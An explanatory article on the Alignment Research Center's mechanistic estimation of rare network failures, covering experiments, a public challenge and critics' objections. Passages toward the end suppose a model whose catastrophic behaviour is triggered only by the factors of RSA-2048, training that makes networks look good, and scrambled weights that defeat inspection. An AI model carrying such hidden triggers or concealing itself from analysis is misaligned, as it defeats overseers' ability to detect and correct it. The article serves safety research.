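The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would keep the estimator accurate as training changes the weights. ARC suspects that it could use an explanation built up during training to identify which higher-order patterns to track.

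Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. They used cumulant propagation to estimate how far apart the two networks' outputs were on average, and adjusted the student's weights to reduce the estimate. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on random inputs. The researchers suggest this may be because the guarantees no longer hold once the student is partly trained.

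No published mechanistic estimator appears to beat sampling on a fully trained network yet. The closest attempt uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. The Alignment Research Center reported in 2025 that it could record the important higher-order patterns in its explanation of the network, but didn't yet have an efficient way to add up their effects in the general case.

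Even very small trained networks have behaviour that is difficult to estimate from their internals. Alignment Research Center (ARC) presents the recurrent networks and transformers in its *AlgZoo* collection as challenging test cases, though they are trained on algorithmic tasks and have only 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest that starts with networks whose weights are random. AIcrowd, which is running the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and says existing methods break down in deeper networks even when the weights are random.

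### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, criticises the programme in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025). He argues that rare conditions may be correlated in the inputs, and that an analysis of the network can't detect this. In his example, a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each quality appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Assuming independence gives a failure probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, and the network's weights may not reflect this.

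According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge of such links. He calls this a reasonable position, but says it would make the estimates less useful for predicting ordinary failures. He also says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what "as well as the model knows" means.

According to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, researchers can study the inputs by sampling, because nobody has optimised the world to deceive them. They can then keep mechanistic analysis for the network, which training may have optimised to look good. This division is sensible, but sampling the inputs still misses rare combinations.

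Matolcsi's main doubt is whether mechanistic estimates are possible at all for a large language model. He asks how anyone could calculate the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular threat. Chains over completions might find some of the many unlikely ways to reach that ending, but a mechanistic estimate would have to account for all the important ones.

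He also points out that Wu and Hilton's experiment was a negative result for ARC, since the method closest to its ideas performed worse than importance sampling. The 2026 result is a partial answer, because a mechanistic method beat direct sampling by a wide margin. But the networks were untrained and much simpler than a transformer, so the result does little to settle his doubt about language models.

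Another objection is that some triggers are unlikely to appear in any test distribution. A model could cause a catastrophe only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Even a perfect estimate of the catastrophe's probability would then be astronomically small, and training the model to reduce it would hardly change the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center accepts that this is a problem and says the method would need to handle input distributions that nobody can yet sample from.

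ARC also points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Reading the weights of a network scrambled this way would be no better than running it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights couldn't do this.

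Someone who had returned to ARC says, in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (a companion to Matolcsi's post), that ARC's answers to such criticisms have become clearer and more falsifiable, though perhaps no more comforting. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate. As one possible test, the 2026 overview says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".
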